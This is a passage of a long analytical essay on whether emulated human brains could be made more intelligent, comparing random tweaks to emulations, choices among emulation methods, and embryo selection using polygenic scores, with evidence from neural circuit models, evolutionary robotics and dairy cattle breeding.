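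The tweaks in *The Age of Em* are the exception. An operator can change a whole brain region without knowing how it works, much as a psychiatrist does by prescribing a drug. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review: Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) that a tweak could be more precise than a drug because it could act on only one small region, and that an emulation has no body to suffer side effects.

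Hanson expects that once operators have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks, competition will push almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. This is a forecast about wages, and it doesn't limit how much the tweaks could achieve. If each one added a tenth of an IQ point, an invented number, and their effects added up, the total gain would be 100 points. In practice many would overlap or suit only certain jobs, but a limited set could still produce a large gain.

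In June 2016 Rafal Smigrodzki argued on the Extropy Institute's mailing list that brains should be easier to modify than ordinary software, because they are modular, with separate parts for separate jobs, and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles. Smigrodzki's evidence included the brain-machine interface, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software bypass much of the brain's own machinery for moving a limb. In the same thread, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, or whether a few principles would be enough without a mass of other detail. He compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, which is very hard for people to read. He wrote that programmers try to rejuvenate old systems by reorganising them, but with "only limited success".

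Hanson is right that a single kind of device is weak evidence of modularity. It is harder to defend the assumption that brains would stay poorly understood once people could emulate them. Alexander expects emulation to speed up brain science greatly, since researchers could alter a brain without killing anyone and run controlled trials on thousands of copies. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, but his typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years. Researchers who could watch every neuron of a working mind for that long might learn to do much more than tweak it. Hanson could answer that programmers have complete access to old software and still struggle to rework it.

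His argument also depends on copying a brain being much easier than understanding one. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum notes that advocates of emulation count on having to understand only the brain's parts and how they interact. Mandelbaum doubts that a wiring diagram would be enough to reproduce a mind. If researchers also had to work out which chemical details matter to thought, they would probably learn a good deal about how thought works, and could then try something better than random changes.

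The philosopher David Chalmers raised a different doubt in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if improving the method produces more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since people who get better at it don't have cleverer babies. Emulation isn't either, because once a copy is accurate, a better method only makes it more like the person it came from. Chalmers allows that emulations might still exceed humans through faster hardware, large groups of copies, modified brains or lessons from studying emulations. He argues that emulation alone doesn't provide a way to greater intelligence, whereas Hanson argues that modification, the obvious next step, would be hard.

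### Surviving damage and benefiting from it

The usual reply to Hanson is that brains are tough. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. If a mind can survive that, it should survive small changes to some of its synapses. Someone who discussed the question with Hanson got the impression that he wasn't sure evolutionary methods would fail to make emulations much more intelligent, although he didn't expect them to change em society dramatically.

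The surgical cases are less reassuring than they sound. These children do better than one would expect after losing half a brain, but most have a weak hand and can see only half of the normal visual field. The removed hemisphere was usually diseased, so the other one may have taken over some of its work before the operation. Children also have years of growth in which to adapt, while adults who lose most of one hemisphere to a stroke usually fare much worse. Early emulations would probably be copies of adults, and the model might not reproduce the slow rewiring that recovery depends on.

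Brains may also be tough only against the kinds of trouble our ancestors met. The economist James Miller, in *Singularity Rising*, points out that a person can take a blow to the head, catch a parasite or move to a different climate and still think much as before. Miller takes this as a reason to expect that a mind could survive being moved to a computer, but he warns that the move might introduce changes that evolution never had a chance to protect us against. His warning applies even more to deliberate changes. People have always lost brain cells, but none of our ancestors had a random amount added to the strength of every synapse at once.

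Even a brain that tolerated all such changes might not benefit from any of them. In the selection formula, toughness helps the operator by lowering h, the average harm. But whatever protects a brain from harmful changes will probably weaken useful ones too, which lowers σ, the spread. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 variants, with an average harm of 10 points and a spread of 8, the best variant would gain 8 points instead of 16 if the brain halved the effect of every change. Toughness makes selection more rewarding only if it reduces harm more than it reduces improvement.

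Injuries that made people more able would be better evidence for the operator. Doctors have described patients who developed striking musical or artistic skill after a head injury or during dementia. Such cases are rare, and the patients have usually lost other abilities. Rarity alone wouldn't stop an operator who could test thousands of variants, but a gain in one skill at the expense of others isn't an increase in general intelligence.

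Damage could also help by making an emulation cheaper to run. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that human brains may owe their adaptability to a very large toolbox of mental modules, much as single-celled organisms rely on a large stock of chemical reactions. If so, brains have "a lot of extra capacity", in the words of the post, and an operator could discard many modules that a particular job doesn't need. One reader asked whether the result would still be an em. Another expected that ems without the parts we use to compete for status or enjoy stories would stop behaving like normal people, which would weaken Hanson's forecasts about em society.

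Developers would have a strong incentive to look for improvements. In a comment on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Alexander's review, a reader argued that an em able to do the same work on 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry, and that its developers could then live off the licence fees. The same incentive would apply to a slightly more able em. Hanson's view that brains are hard to improve therefore has to remain true even with a large, well-funded search for improvements.

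### Millions of versions of one small circuit

Brain injuries mostly show what happens when something is missing. The best-known experiment on random settings of a working circuit used a computer model of the neurons that drive part of a lobster's stomach. These neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the voltage of the receiving neuron. They also made five or six versions of each neuron and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

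About four million of them, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including the lengths of the bursts and the gaps between them. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent, fell within the normal range on all 15. These circuits included every possible combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength that the team had tried. The seventh nearly always had to be weak.

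Both sides can use these results. A circuit can work normally with widely different settings, so a change doesn't have to be exactly right to be harmless. But nearly 98 percent of the settings failed the stricter test, and the odds would presumably have been worse with arbitrary neurons, because the team had picked its versions from a database of almost 1.7 million for behaving like the real ones. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits have such varied settings.

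An operator would start with a working brain and change it a little, rather than choose settings at random from the whole range. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, came closer to that procedure. It built 100 models of the same circuit, with different settings but similar normal rhythms, and altered the settings at random by up to 100 percent. The larger the changes, the fewer of the altered circuits kept the rhythm. All 100 models were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own properties, such as how easily sodium and potassium flow through their membranes, than to changes in the synapses. Part of this difference may be because the study altered 27 cell properties at once but only seven synapses.

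The models also differed in how much change they could tolerate, although their rhythms had been similar beforehand. If this held for whole brains, two emulations with equal test scores could react very differently to the same alteration. An operator might then do better to look first for an emulation that tolerated change well, even if it wasn't the cleverest available.

Neither experiment could have found an improvement, because the best possible result was a normal rhythm. They help us estimate how often changes do harm, but not how often a change to a human brain would make it more intelligent.

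Prinz and colleagues suggest that living circuits reach a working combination by tuning themselves. For example, a neuron that has too few of one kind of channel because of a genetic change may compensate by altering others. A faithful emulation would include this self-tuning, which might gradually undo an operator's changes, including the good ones. An emulation without it would keep the changes but would probably be more fragile than the original brain. So an operator might want self-tuning on while the emulation recovered from a change, and off once the change had proved useful. Nobody knows whether a brain could work properly for long without self-tuning.

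### If a change would help, why hasn't evolution made it?

For hundreds of millions of years, evolution has altered brains at random and kept the useful changes. If a simple change made brains better without any drawback, it should already be common. Do the Math's *Shortcut Brains* (2024) similarly argues that brains must have drawbacks, or every creature would have an enormous one.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues measured some of those drawbacks in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain* (2013). They bred guppies for either large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 percent bigger than in the small-brained lines. In a test where the fish had to learn to tell different numbers of symbols apart to find food, large-brained females did better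 than small-brained ones, but males showed no such difference. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring.

The guppy experiment is some evidence against a strong version of the fragility argument, since two rounds of selection produced bigger brains and, at least in females, better learning. But the researchers selected among inherited differences, and each fish then grew a brain to match its genes, whereas an operator would alter finished brains. One learning test in one sex is also a narrow basis for claims about intelligence. For emulations, the more useful finding is that the drawbacks affected the gut and reproduction, since software has no gut and doesn't bear young.

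Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of reasoning into a general test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed improvement to human beings, they ask why we haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody has a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. A good answer might be that conditions have changed since our ancestors evolved, that evolution favoured something other than what we want, or that evolution could not have produced the improvement.

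An operator would benefit a great deal from running emulations under different conditions from those in which brains evolved. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An emulation needs no food and has no skull, and the time a signal takes to cross its brain is a setting in the model, so a larger brain need not have slower connections. Neurons may also fire sparingly partly because firing uses energy. An operator could try making them more active without a body having to supply that energy, though seizures would remain a risk.

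Computing power would replace food as the limit on brain size. A brain with twice as many neurons and synapses would need about twice as much computing, so it would run at about half the speed on the same hardware. An operator who wanted one extraordinary mind might gladly pay for the extra computing. An employer in Hanson's economy, where most ems barely earn the cost of their hardware, would want the bigger brain only if it did at least twice as much useful work for each hour it experienced.

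Other tradeoffs come from how thinking works, and moving to software doesn't remove them. Alexander thinks employers would keep ems on the equivalent of a permanent stimulant. Hanson replied that a wandering mind may neglect the current task but helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that breaks make workers more productive for reasons largely unrelated to motivation. Similarly, synapses that change more readily may speed up learning but may also overwrite old memories sooner. Why evolution hasn't already made changes like these is still a serious question.

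The second answer, that evolution favoured something else, is easier to accept. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, and the guppies show that this can conflict with having a better brain. An operator who wanted only intelligence could accept a variant that would have made a poor parent or a weak fighter. But they might regret losing other traits that evolution favoured, such as caution or an interest in other people, since an emulation would have to work with others.

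Evolution can get stuck with a poor arrangement because it usually proceeds by small steps, and each new version has to compete with the old one straight away. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. An operator who made small random changes and kept only the immediate improvements would tend to get stuck in the same way. They might escape this limit by making several matching changes at once, or by continuing to work on variants that were worse at first, but choosing which to try would take some of the understanding that Hanson thinks they would lack.

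Evolution also couldn't adjust synapses one at a time. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, far too few to specify every synapse, so most details of an adult brain come from growth and experience. An emulation's operator could change any of these details, so evolution's failure to make a particular change of this kind is not evidence for or against it.

For an operator who wants changes that work widely, the most promising are those whose main drawback was the burden they put on the body. Adding neurons is the clearest example, but it is also among the hardest changes to make. Adjusting firing thresholds, receptor strength or learning speed would be much easier. However, genes already influence all three, so evolution has probably tried many such adjustments. Any large improvement left to find there would most likely depend on using more energy than a biological body could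 spare, a limit that emulations don't have.

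## How does selecting the means of building minds differ from selecting minds?

Selection of the means is choosing among things that produce minds, such as genes, programmes for growing brains in software, or methods of emulating brains. The person who proposed selecting embryos expected it to create far fewer defective minds than direct selection would, because it would act on genes and not on minds that are already running. The same reasoning seems to apply to the other means.

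For genomes, the argument needs four premises.

1. Rejecting a genome does not reject a mind, because the choice comes before a brain has formed.
2. Somebody can predict from a genome, well enough to be useful, how intelligent the person will be.
3. Nearly all the genomes on offer build healthy minds.
4. Emulating the person who grows up goes wrong no more often than emulating anyone else.

If all four hold, the operator gets a more intelligent original and only the defective emulations that copying would have produced anyway.

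The claim about timing is true of embryos. In a round with 1,000 candidates, an operator who alters copies creates 1,000 minds, while parents who choose among 1,000 embryos create one. Whether this is also morally better is a separate question. The advantage depends on being able to predict traits from genomes, since otherwise the only way to compare two genomes is to raise two children.

### Prediction instead of trial

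Dairy breeders have used both methods on a large scale. A bull gives no milk, so for decades they judged young bulls by their daughters' milk. According to *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*, German breeders mated each bull to a roughly representative sample of cows and waited for the daughters. Genomic selection removed most of this wait. Breeders now read a calf's DNA at many points and add up the estimated effects of the variants they find.

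Prediction is less accurate than a trial, but much faster. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that in North American Holsteins, the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born, has fallen from six years to three for bulls since 2009. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) compared French bulls born before and after genomic selection began. Yearly genetic gains rose by 33 percent in Holsteins, 50 percent in Montbéliardes and 71 percent in Normandes.

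Breeders can explain this by dividing the selection formula by the generation interval, L:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L

Suppose that when breeders give up trials, r falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and L falls from six years to three. The yearly gain then rises by 56 percent, although these values of r are invented. Prediction also raises i. *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment* points out that testing bulls through their daughters is so expensive that breeders could try only a few. Reading DNA is cheap enough for them to consider many more.

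However, the accuracy of a prediction depends on the data behind it, because breeders have to estimate the effect of each variant from animals that have already been measured. The same article cites a calculation that, for a moderately heritable trait, if genomic selection halves the generation interval, breeders need about 2,000 animals with their own measurements to match the old method, or about 3,500 with ten measured offspring each. For human intelligence, the equivalent is a large group of people whose DNA has been read and whose abilities have been tested. Those people would have lived anyway, so nobody has to create a mind to train the prediction.

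An operator could also learn to predict the effects of changes to an emulation, but only by running altered copies. Suppose the operator lists 200 possible changes and gives each of 2,000 copies a random half of the list. As in the earlier invented example, the copies lose 10 IQ points on average, with a spread of 8. The best copy would be about 17 points above the original, and about 1,800 of the copies would be below it. But by comparing the copies with and without each change, the operator could estimate its average effect to within about half a point. If the effects simply added up, a copy with only the 90 or so helpful changes would be about 75 points above the original.

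The effects probably wouldn't add up so neatly in a brain, and the operator would have to run the final combination to find out. Still, the example shows that prediction can work for things other than genomes. Genomes are unusual because the trials have already happened, without producing defective minds.

### Genes that have already built brains

Each common human gene variant has helped build the brains of millions of people who survived long enough to have children. Most changes to an adult emulation would have no such track record.

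Biologists find the same contrast in wild populations. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* notes that populations often adapt through variants they already have, partly because a new mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears by chance before it can spread. Some existing variants have already proved useful elsewhere. Sticklebacks living in the sea carry a few variants that are common in freshwater populations, so when they colonise a lake, some of the variants they need are what *Parallel genetic evolution and speciation from standing variation* calls "pretested". Biologists don't yet know how often adaptation relies on pretested variants, and a human variant that has survived selection may still do nothing for intelligence.

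Survival is also a poor test for variants that do harm only when inherited from both parents. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had 16,000 daughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. Howard reports in *How a ‘Nonsense’ Genetic Mutation from a Bull Born in 1962* that Chief's chromosomes make up almost 14 percent of the genome of American Holsteins. Chief also carried a mutation that kills a calf in the womb if it inherits a copy from each parent, and the mutation has caused about half a million miscarriages worldwide. Animals with a single copy are healthy, so Chief's own record did not reveal the mutation. Commercial tests of 246,773 Holsteins later found 5,299 with one copy and none with two, although random mating would have produced about 28 with two.

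Chief's case doesn't show that genetic selection is as risky as altering finished brains. Every child has a new combination of genes, and most children are healthy. The risk grows when many parents choose the same few genomes, because relatives are then more likely to have children together. A programme to raise a handful of people for emulation would largely avoid this problem.

Genetic selection can also damage traits that nobody measures. Between 1964 and 2004, American Holstein breeders raised the average annual milk yield by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, cows began taking about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a comparison herd in Minnesota that received the same care as a selected herd but was not selected for milk. Neither its yield nor its fertility changed, which is good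 evidence that selection, not better feed, caused both trends. Most of the selected cows were presumably healthy by ordinary standards, so a breeder who looked only for defective animals could have missed the decline. Selecting genomes for intelligence could likewise make everyone selected slightly worse in some way that the test left out, while producing few impaired people.

Good genomes are also easier to combine than altered brains, for the reasons that favour cattle breeders. The earlier suggestion that an operator might blend lightly altered copies of one person now looks doubtful. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* averaged the weights of 50 good variants of one language model and tested the result on seven tasks. The averaged model's scores differed from the unaltered model's by between −1.5 and +3.3 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the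 averaged model scored 62.0 percent and the unaltered model 63.3, whereas 50 variants from a larger search scored 80.7 percent by voting. A vote among 50 altered emulations might work as well, but the operator would have to keep all 50 running, and voting would not make any of them more intelligent.

### Recipes and connections

Evolutionary computing, which improves designs much as direct selection would improve emulations, offers a small-scale comparison of the two routes. Researchers can encode a neural network in two ways. In a direct encoding, each gene sets one connection, so a mutation changes only that connection. In an indirect encoding, the genes form a compact recipe that a program expands into a network, so one mutation can change many connections together.

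*Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) explains the difference with two well-known methods. NEAT encodes a neural network directly, while HyperNEAT encodes it indirectly, by evolving a smaller network that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the strength of their connection. Applying the smaller network to every pair of neurons fills in the larger one.

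The human genome is also a compact recipe. Its roughly three billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes, while the earlier estimate for storing a human brain was 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, about two to three million times as much. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also estimates the gap between the genome and the brain's wiring at six orders of magnitude or more. Similar compression can work for artificial networks on a smaller scale. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks generated from a compact "genome" had far fewer numbers to learn than networks trained directly, and did as well on two kinds of task.

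*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) used simulated four-legged robots to test whether recipes make selection work better. A network controlled each robot's 12 joints, and robots were scored on the distance they covered in six seconds. HyperNEAT evolved recipes for networks with 800 connections, and the shortest successful recipe had 26 links. One direct method evolved the 800 connections separately, and standard NEAT could also add new neurons. Each method had 50 attempts, with 150 robots in each of 1,000 generations.

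HyperNEAT's robots bounded or galloped with their legs in step, while most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped and eventually fell over. The researchers then made some joints faulty, each by a different fixed angle of up to 2.5 degrees, so that the legs were no longer alike. HyperNEAT still did better with one faulty joint, but the direct methods did better with eight or more. Recipes repeat a pattern well but handle exceptions badly. In a simpler test, where 90 percent of the connections needed the same strength, HyperNEAT gave every connection that strength within a few generations, but hundreds of generations later it still hadn't corrected the other 10 percent.

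Mutations to HyperNEAT's recipes also had larger effects, both good and bad. About 5.8 percent of its mutated offspring scored more than 20 times as high as their parents, compared with 0.35 and 0.21 percent for the direct methods. The scoring rule magnified small gains in distance, so these robots were not 20 times faster. HyperNEAT also produced more of the very worst offspring.

Tarapore and Mouret (2014), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, measured the damage more closely. They evolved controllers for a simulated six-legged robot, then mutated the best ones 20,000 times for each encoding. The typical mutation reduced walking distance by 11.9 percent with a direct encoding, 78.9 percent with a recipe in the style of HyperNEAT, and 43.1 percent with another kind of recipe.

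These figures don't settle whether recipes are safer, because the controllers were very different. The directly encoded one was a set of simple rhythm generators described by 23 numbers, while the HyperNEAT-style recipe built a neural network. When Tarapore and Mouret used a recipe to produce the same 23 numbers, the typical loss was 12.7 percent, almost the same as with direct encoding. The kind of controller mattered much more than whether a recipe had produced it.

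Both experiments have limited bearing on embryo selection. They compare new mutations in a recipe with new changes to connections, but parents who select an embryo choose among variants that people already carry. The robots' networks also had at most a few thousand connections, and they neither grew nor learned. The experiments do weigh against the argument that acting on genes must be safe because a genome is a compact recipe. Any safety has to come from the long testing of human genes, and perhaps from the way a growing brain compensates for faults.

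Clune and colleagues got their best results by using both encodings in turn. HyperNEAT evolved the overall pattern, and then the direct method adjusted individual connections. This beat HyperNEAT alone by 5 percent with no faulty joints and by 64 percent with eight. *Improving HybrID* (Helms and Clune, 2017) later tested ways to choose the switching point automatically. Clune and colleagues suggest that in nature, learning may make the fine adjustments.

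An operator could combine the two routes by emulating someone who grew from a selected genome and then making small changes to copies. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) describes a way to make such changes less disruptive. The method calculates how strongly a network's output responds to each connection, then divides the planned change by that sensitivity, so the most sensitive connections change least. This predicts how much a change will disturb the network but not whether it will help, so the operator would still have to run every variant, each of them a mind, to find the good ones.

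### Choosing how to emulate

Genomes are only one of the means of producing an emulation. Somebody also has to choose how to preserve and scan the brain, how to trace its wiring, which model of a neuron to use, and how synapses should change with experience. An operator could select among the alternatives for each, but there is no large population of emulations from which to predict how a new method will turn out.

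Testing the steps separately can replace some trials. Researchers can scan a piece of tissue, have people check the wiring by hand, and count the software's mistakes. They can compare a model neuron with recordings from a real one, and they can emulate an animal first, which at least avoids experiments on human minds. But a method can pass all these tests and still fail in a whole human brain, where thousands of small errors act together and where abilities with no equivalent in a mouse, such as language or long-term planning, might fail. The operator has to run a human emulation to find out whether the complete method produces a healthy human mind.

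Selecting the means of building minds could involve tuning a constant like the one in Philip Shiu's fly model, a single hand-tuned value that scales the strength of every connection. If the constant were much too low, signals would presumably die out, and if it were much too high, most of the brain might fire at once. An operator who tuned a human emulation this way could, with the wrong values, run a mind that barely responds or one that is having a seizure.

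The number of trials grows quickly with the number of settings. A method with five settings and four plausible values for each would have 1,024 combinations. Changing one setting at a time would take only 16 runs, but that works only if the best value of each setting doesn't depend on the others. The lobster models suggest that the best values often do depend on each other. A careful operator would stop each run at the first sign of trouble, although some faults would take longer to appear.

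Selecting among emulation methods also offers only limited gains in intelligence, as Chalmers's point about extendible methods implies. An operator who selected methods by fidelity would at best match the original's intelligence. One who selected them by test score might do better, but only by favouring a method whose errors happened to raise the score, which amounts to selecting minds directly.

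Growth programmes are a harder case, because they could in principle produce minds beyond the human range. A growth programme would build a brain in software from a set of rules, as an embryo builds one from its genes. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes related early work by Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass, who evolved the probabilities with which different types of neuron connect. Some of the resulting networks could control movement. They had to test each set of probabilities in an actual network, which takes only computing time when the network is made of simple model neurons. With human-scale brains, testing each candidate programme would mean growing a child, and the rejected programmes would leave damaged children behind. At a hundred times human speed, a childhood of 20 years would take about ten weeks, so an operator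 could run many of them.

The operator could not judge growth programmes by prediction alone, because a prediction trained on living people would assume that genes act as they do in a human body. If a simplified programme left out some of the chemistry of growth, a variant that helps people might do nothing in software, or do harm. The operator would first have to run trials to show that the programme grows ordinary genomes into ordinary minds.

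The main weakness in the case for selecting the means is that only the choice among genomes can avoid defective minds by relying on people who already exist. Every emulation also requires other choices, which cannot rely on them. The case assumes that a person with a selected genome would be no harder to emulate than anyone else. This is probably right, at least if their brain is not very unusual, but they would still be exposed to every fault in the method. The 20 years spent waiting for a selected embryo to grow up would help if researchers used the time to improve the method on animals.

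| | Altered copies | Genomes | Emulation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the choice comes | After the mind has run | Before a brain forms | After an emulation made this way has run |
| What it relies on | Observed performance | Prediction from people already measured | Tests of each step, then observed performance |
| Source of variation | New changes to a finished brain | Variants that living people carry | Engineers' alternatives |
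| Combining good candidates | Difficult, even within one person | Easy, through reproduction | Possible if the settings don't interact |
| Time per round | Days to years | About 20 years | Days to years, plus any new scans |
| Possible gain | Unknown, perhaps beyond the human range | Limited by existing variants and by the accuracy of prediction | Up to the original's own ability |
| Minds rejected | Almost every candidate | None | At least one for each method that fails when run |

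### One choice, many minds

A fault in one altered copy produces one defective mind, provided nobody copies it, whereas a fault in the method affects every emulation made with it. Suppose that 1,000 copies are altered separately, each with a 10 percent chance of a serious fault. About 100 of them will be defective, and the operator can compare them with the rest. If 1,000 emulations instead share one method that has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, the expected number of defective minds is still 100, but there is a 90 percent chance that none are defective and a 10 percent chance that all are. If all are defective, the operator has no healthy emulation to compare them with, so the fault may look like an unavoidable effect of being emulated.

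A shared fault can spread widely before anybody traces it, as it did among Chief's descendants, but the remedy can spread just as widely. Once researchers had identified the mutation, ranchers everywhere could test for it and avoid mating two carriers. An improved neuron model could likewise benefit every emulation that used the old one. Researchers would need to run the trials to find a good method only once, however many minds people later made with it.

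If a defect were discovered late, how much of it could be repaired would depend on which step caused it. If the neuron model was wrong, the operator could rebuild the emulation from the stored scan, though the new version would lack the first one's experiences. If the scan had missed something, such as the chemistry that sets the strength of a synapse, a better model could not recover it. The brain could not be scanned again, because the first scan would have destroyed it, and everyone scanned by that method would have lost the same information.

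## How far could genetic selection raise the intelligence of emulated minds?

A selected genome could become an emulation in two ways. Somebody could select an embryo, wait for the child to grow up, and scan the adult's brain. Or they could grow a brain in software directly from the genome. Companies already sell the embryo tests that the slower route would start with, but nobody knows how to grow a brain in software.

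### One round of embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces embryos in a laboratory, and doctors later place one in the womb. If there are several embryos, a clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, the sum of the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Cattle breeders use similar scores to select animals.

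Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much IQ embryo selection could add if the prediction were perfect. They used the selection formula, with σ now standing for the spread among one couple's embryos, which they set at 7.5 points. This figure assumes that inherited differences account for half of the variance in IQ, or 112.5 of 225 (15 squared). About half of that inherited variance lies between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25, the square of 7.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives 7 to 11 points as the plausible range, so 7.5 is a cautious value.

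Their results come from multiplying 7.5 by the selection intensity. The expected gain over the couple's average is 4.2 IQ points for the best of 2 embryos, 11.5 for the best of 10, 18.8 for the best of 100, and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. These are upper limits, because no real prediction is perfect and no couple has 1,000 embryos.

### What prediction can do in 2026

In 2014 nobody could predict intelligence from DNA well enough for genetic selection to matter. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing among 10 embryos with the best genetic score of 2016 would add about 3 IQ points. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that a 2019 study estimated the same gain for 10 embryos and 2.5 points for five. The researchers also looked at families with about ten adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest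 genetic score for height wasn't the tallest.

Polygenic scores have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) describes one that explains 16.4 percent of the variation in a short reasoning test, a correlation of 0.41, among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict*, reports that the best scores explain up to 18 percent of the variation in cognitive and educational outcomes.

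These percentages come from comparing unrelated people, which makes a score look more useful for selecting embryos than it is. People with different variants may also have grown up in different places or in richer families, and a score can pick up those differences along with the effects of the genes. Embryos from one couple would share parents and a home, so only the part of a score that still predicts differences between siblings helps to choose among them. Emily Merchant of UC Davis cites a score for years of education that explained about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings.

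The 2026 score lost much less. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, its correlation with the test fell from 0.41 to 0.36. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found a larger drop in a different group, so the loss may depend on the score and the people. The test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results. After correcting for this and adding 736 pairs of American children aged nine and ten, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.45 between siblings' genetic scores and their underlying ability.

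The scores of one couple's embryos vary about 71 percent as much as those of unrelated people, so a correlation of about 0.45 between scores and IQ gives a standard deviation in predicted IQ of about 4.8 points among the embryos (0.448 × 15 × 0.71). The table compares the resulting expected gains, in IQ points, with Shulman and Bostrom's ceilings.

| Embryos | Perfect prediction | 2026 score, corrected for the short test | 2026 score, uncorrected |
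|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 12.2 |

Predictive accuracy has therefore risen from about a quarter of the ceiling in 2016 to more than half of it, if the correction for the test's unreliability is sound. The correction is reasonable, since an embryo's genes affect the child's ability but not which questions happen to be on the test. But the corrected figure depends on how accurately researchers have measured the test's reliability, and the uncorrected figure is a fifth lower.

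The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a much lower estimate, with an upper limit of about 6 points for 10 embryos. This implies a standard deviation of about 4 points among embryos, and that inherited differences account for only about 14 percent of the variation in IQ. The 2026 result is hard to reconcile with that limit unless one drops the correction, which lowers the gain to 5.8 points. If the low estimate also came from short tests, the disagreement may be mostly about measurement.

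The Infinitesimal also points out that one person's scores on two IQ tests can differ by about 8 points, so a family could never tell whether the selection had worked for their child, although the gain would still be real on average.

### A real IVF cycle

The calculation assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many don't, because they have abnormal chromosomes, don't survive freezing, fail to implant or are lost to miscarriage. The parents may have to use their second or third choice, or may have only one healthy embryo to begin with. Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients, and the gain from the 2016 score fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The 2026 score is about 2.4 times as good, so the same patients could now expect roughly 1 to 1.7 points.

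Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports a much higher estimate of six IQ points from five embryos, made by Herasight, a company that screens embryos for IQ. This is close to the 5.5 points that the 2026 correlation implies, so the estimate is reasonable for a couple with five healthy embryos and no bad luck afterwards. Couples who need IVF because they have trouble conceiving will often gain less. Healthy young volunteers, or a couple willing to go through several rounds of egg collection, would gain more.

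Small average gains can also look large in advertising. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the testing company Genomic Prediction, on how parents might welcome a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose admission required only an IQ above 145. A gain of six points would raise an average couple's chance of having a child above that threshold from 0.13 percent to 0.47 percent. That more than triples the chance, but the child would still almost certainly not qualify.

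Martschenko and Trejo argue that the embryo-screening industry badly needs regulation, partly because nobody has agreed how accurate a polygenic score should be before a company can sell it. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) includes a warning that most headline claims will be large overestimates unless companies check their scores within families. In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, bioethicists compared one company's product, Nucleus Embryo, with Theranos, the blood-testing firm that collapsed in a fraud scandal. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* notes that professional bodies consider this kind of screening unready for clinical use.

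The 2026 score is part of a commercial product, and the researchers withheld the details of how they built it. All three reviewers at first asked for those details, and one recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editors published the paper anyway, with a note that nobody outside the company can verify how much variation the score explains. However, the researchers ran the same checks on a score built from public data and reached similar conclusions about siblings, which is a good reason to believe the general pattern.

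### What this would add for someone choosing an original

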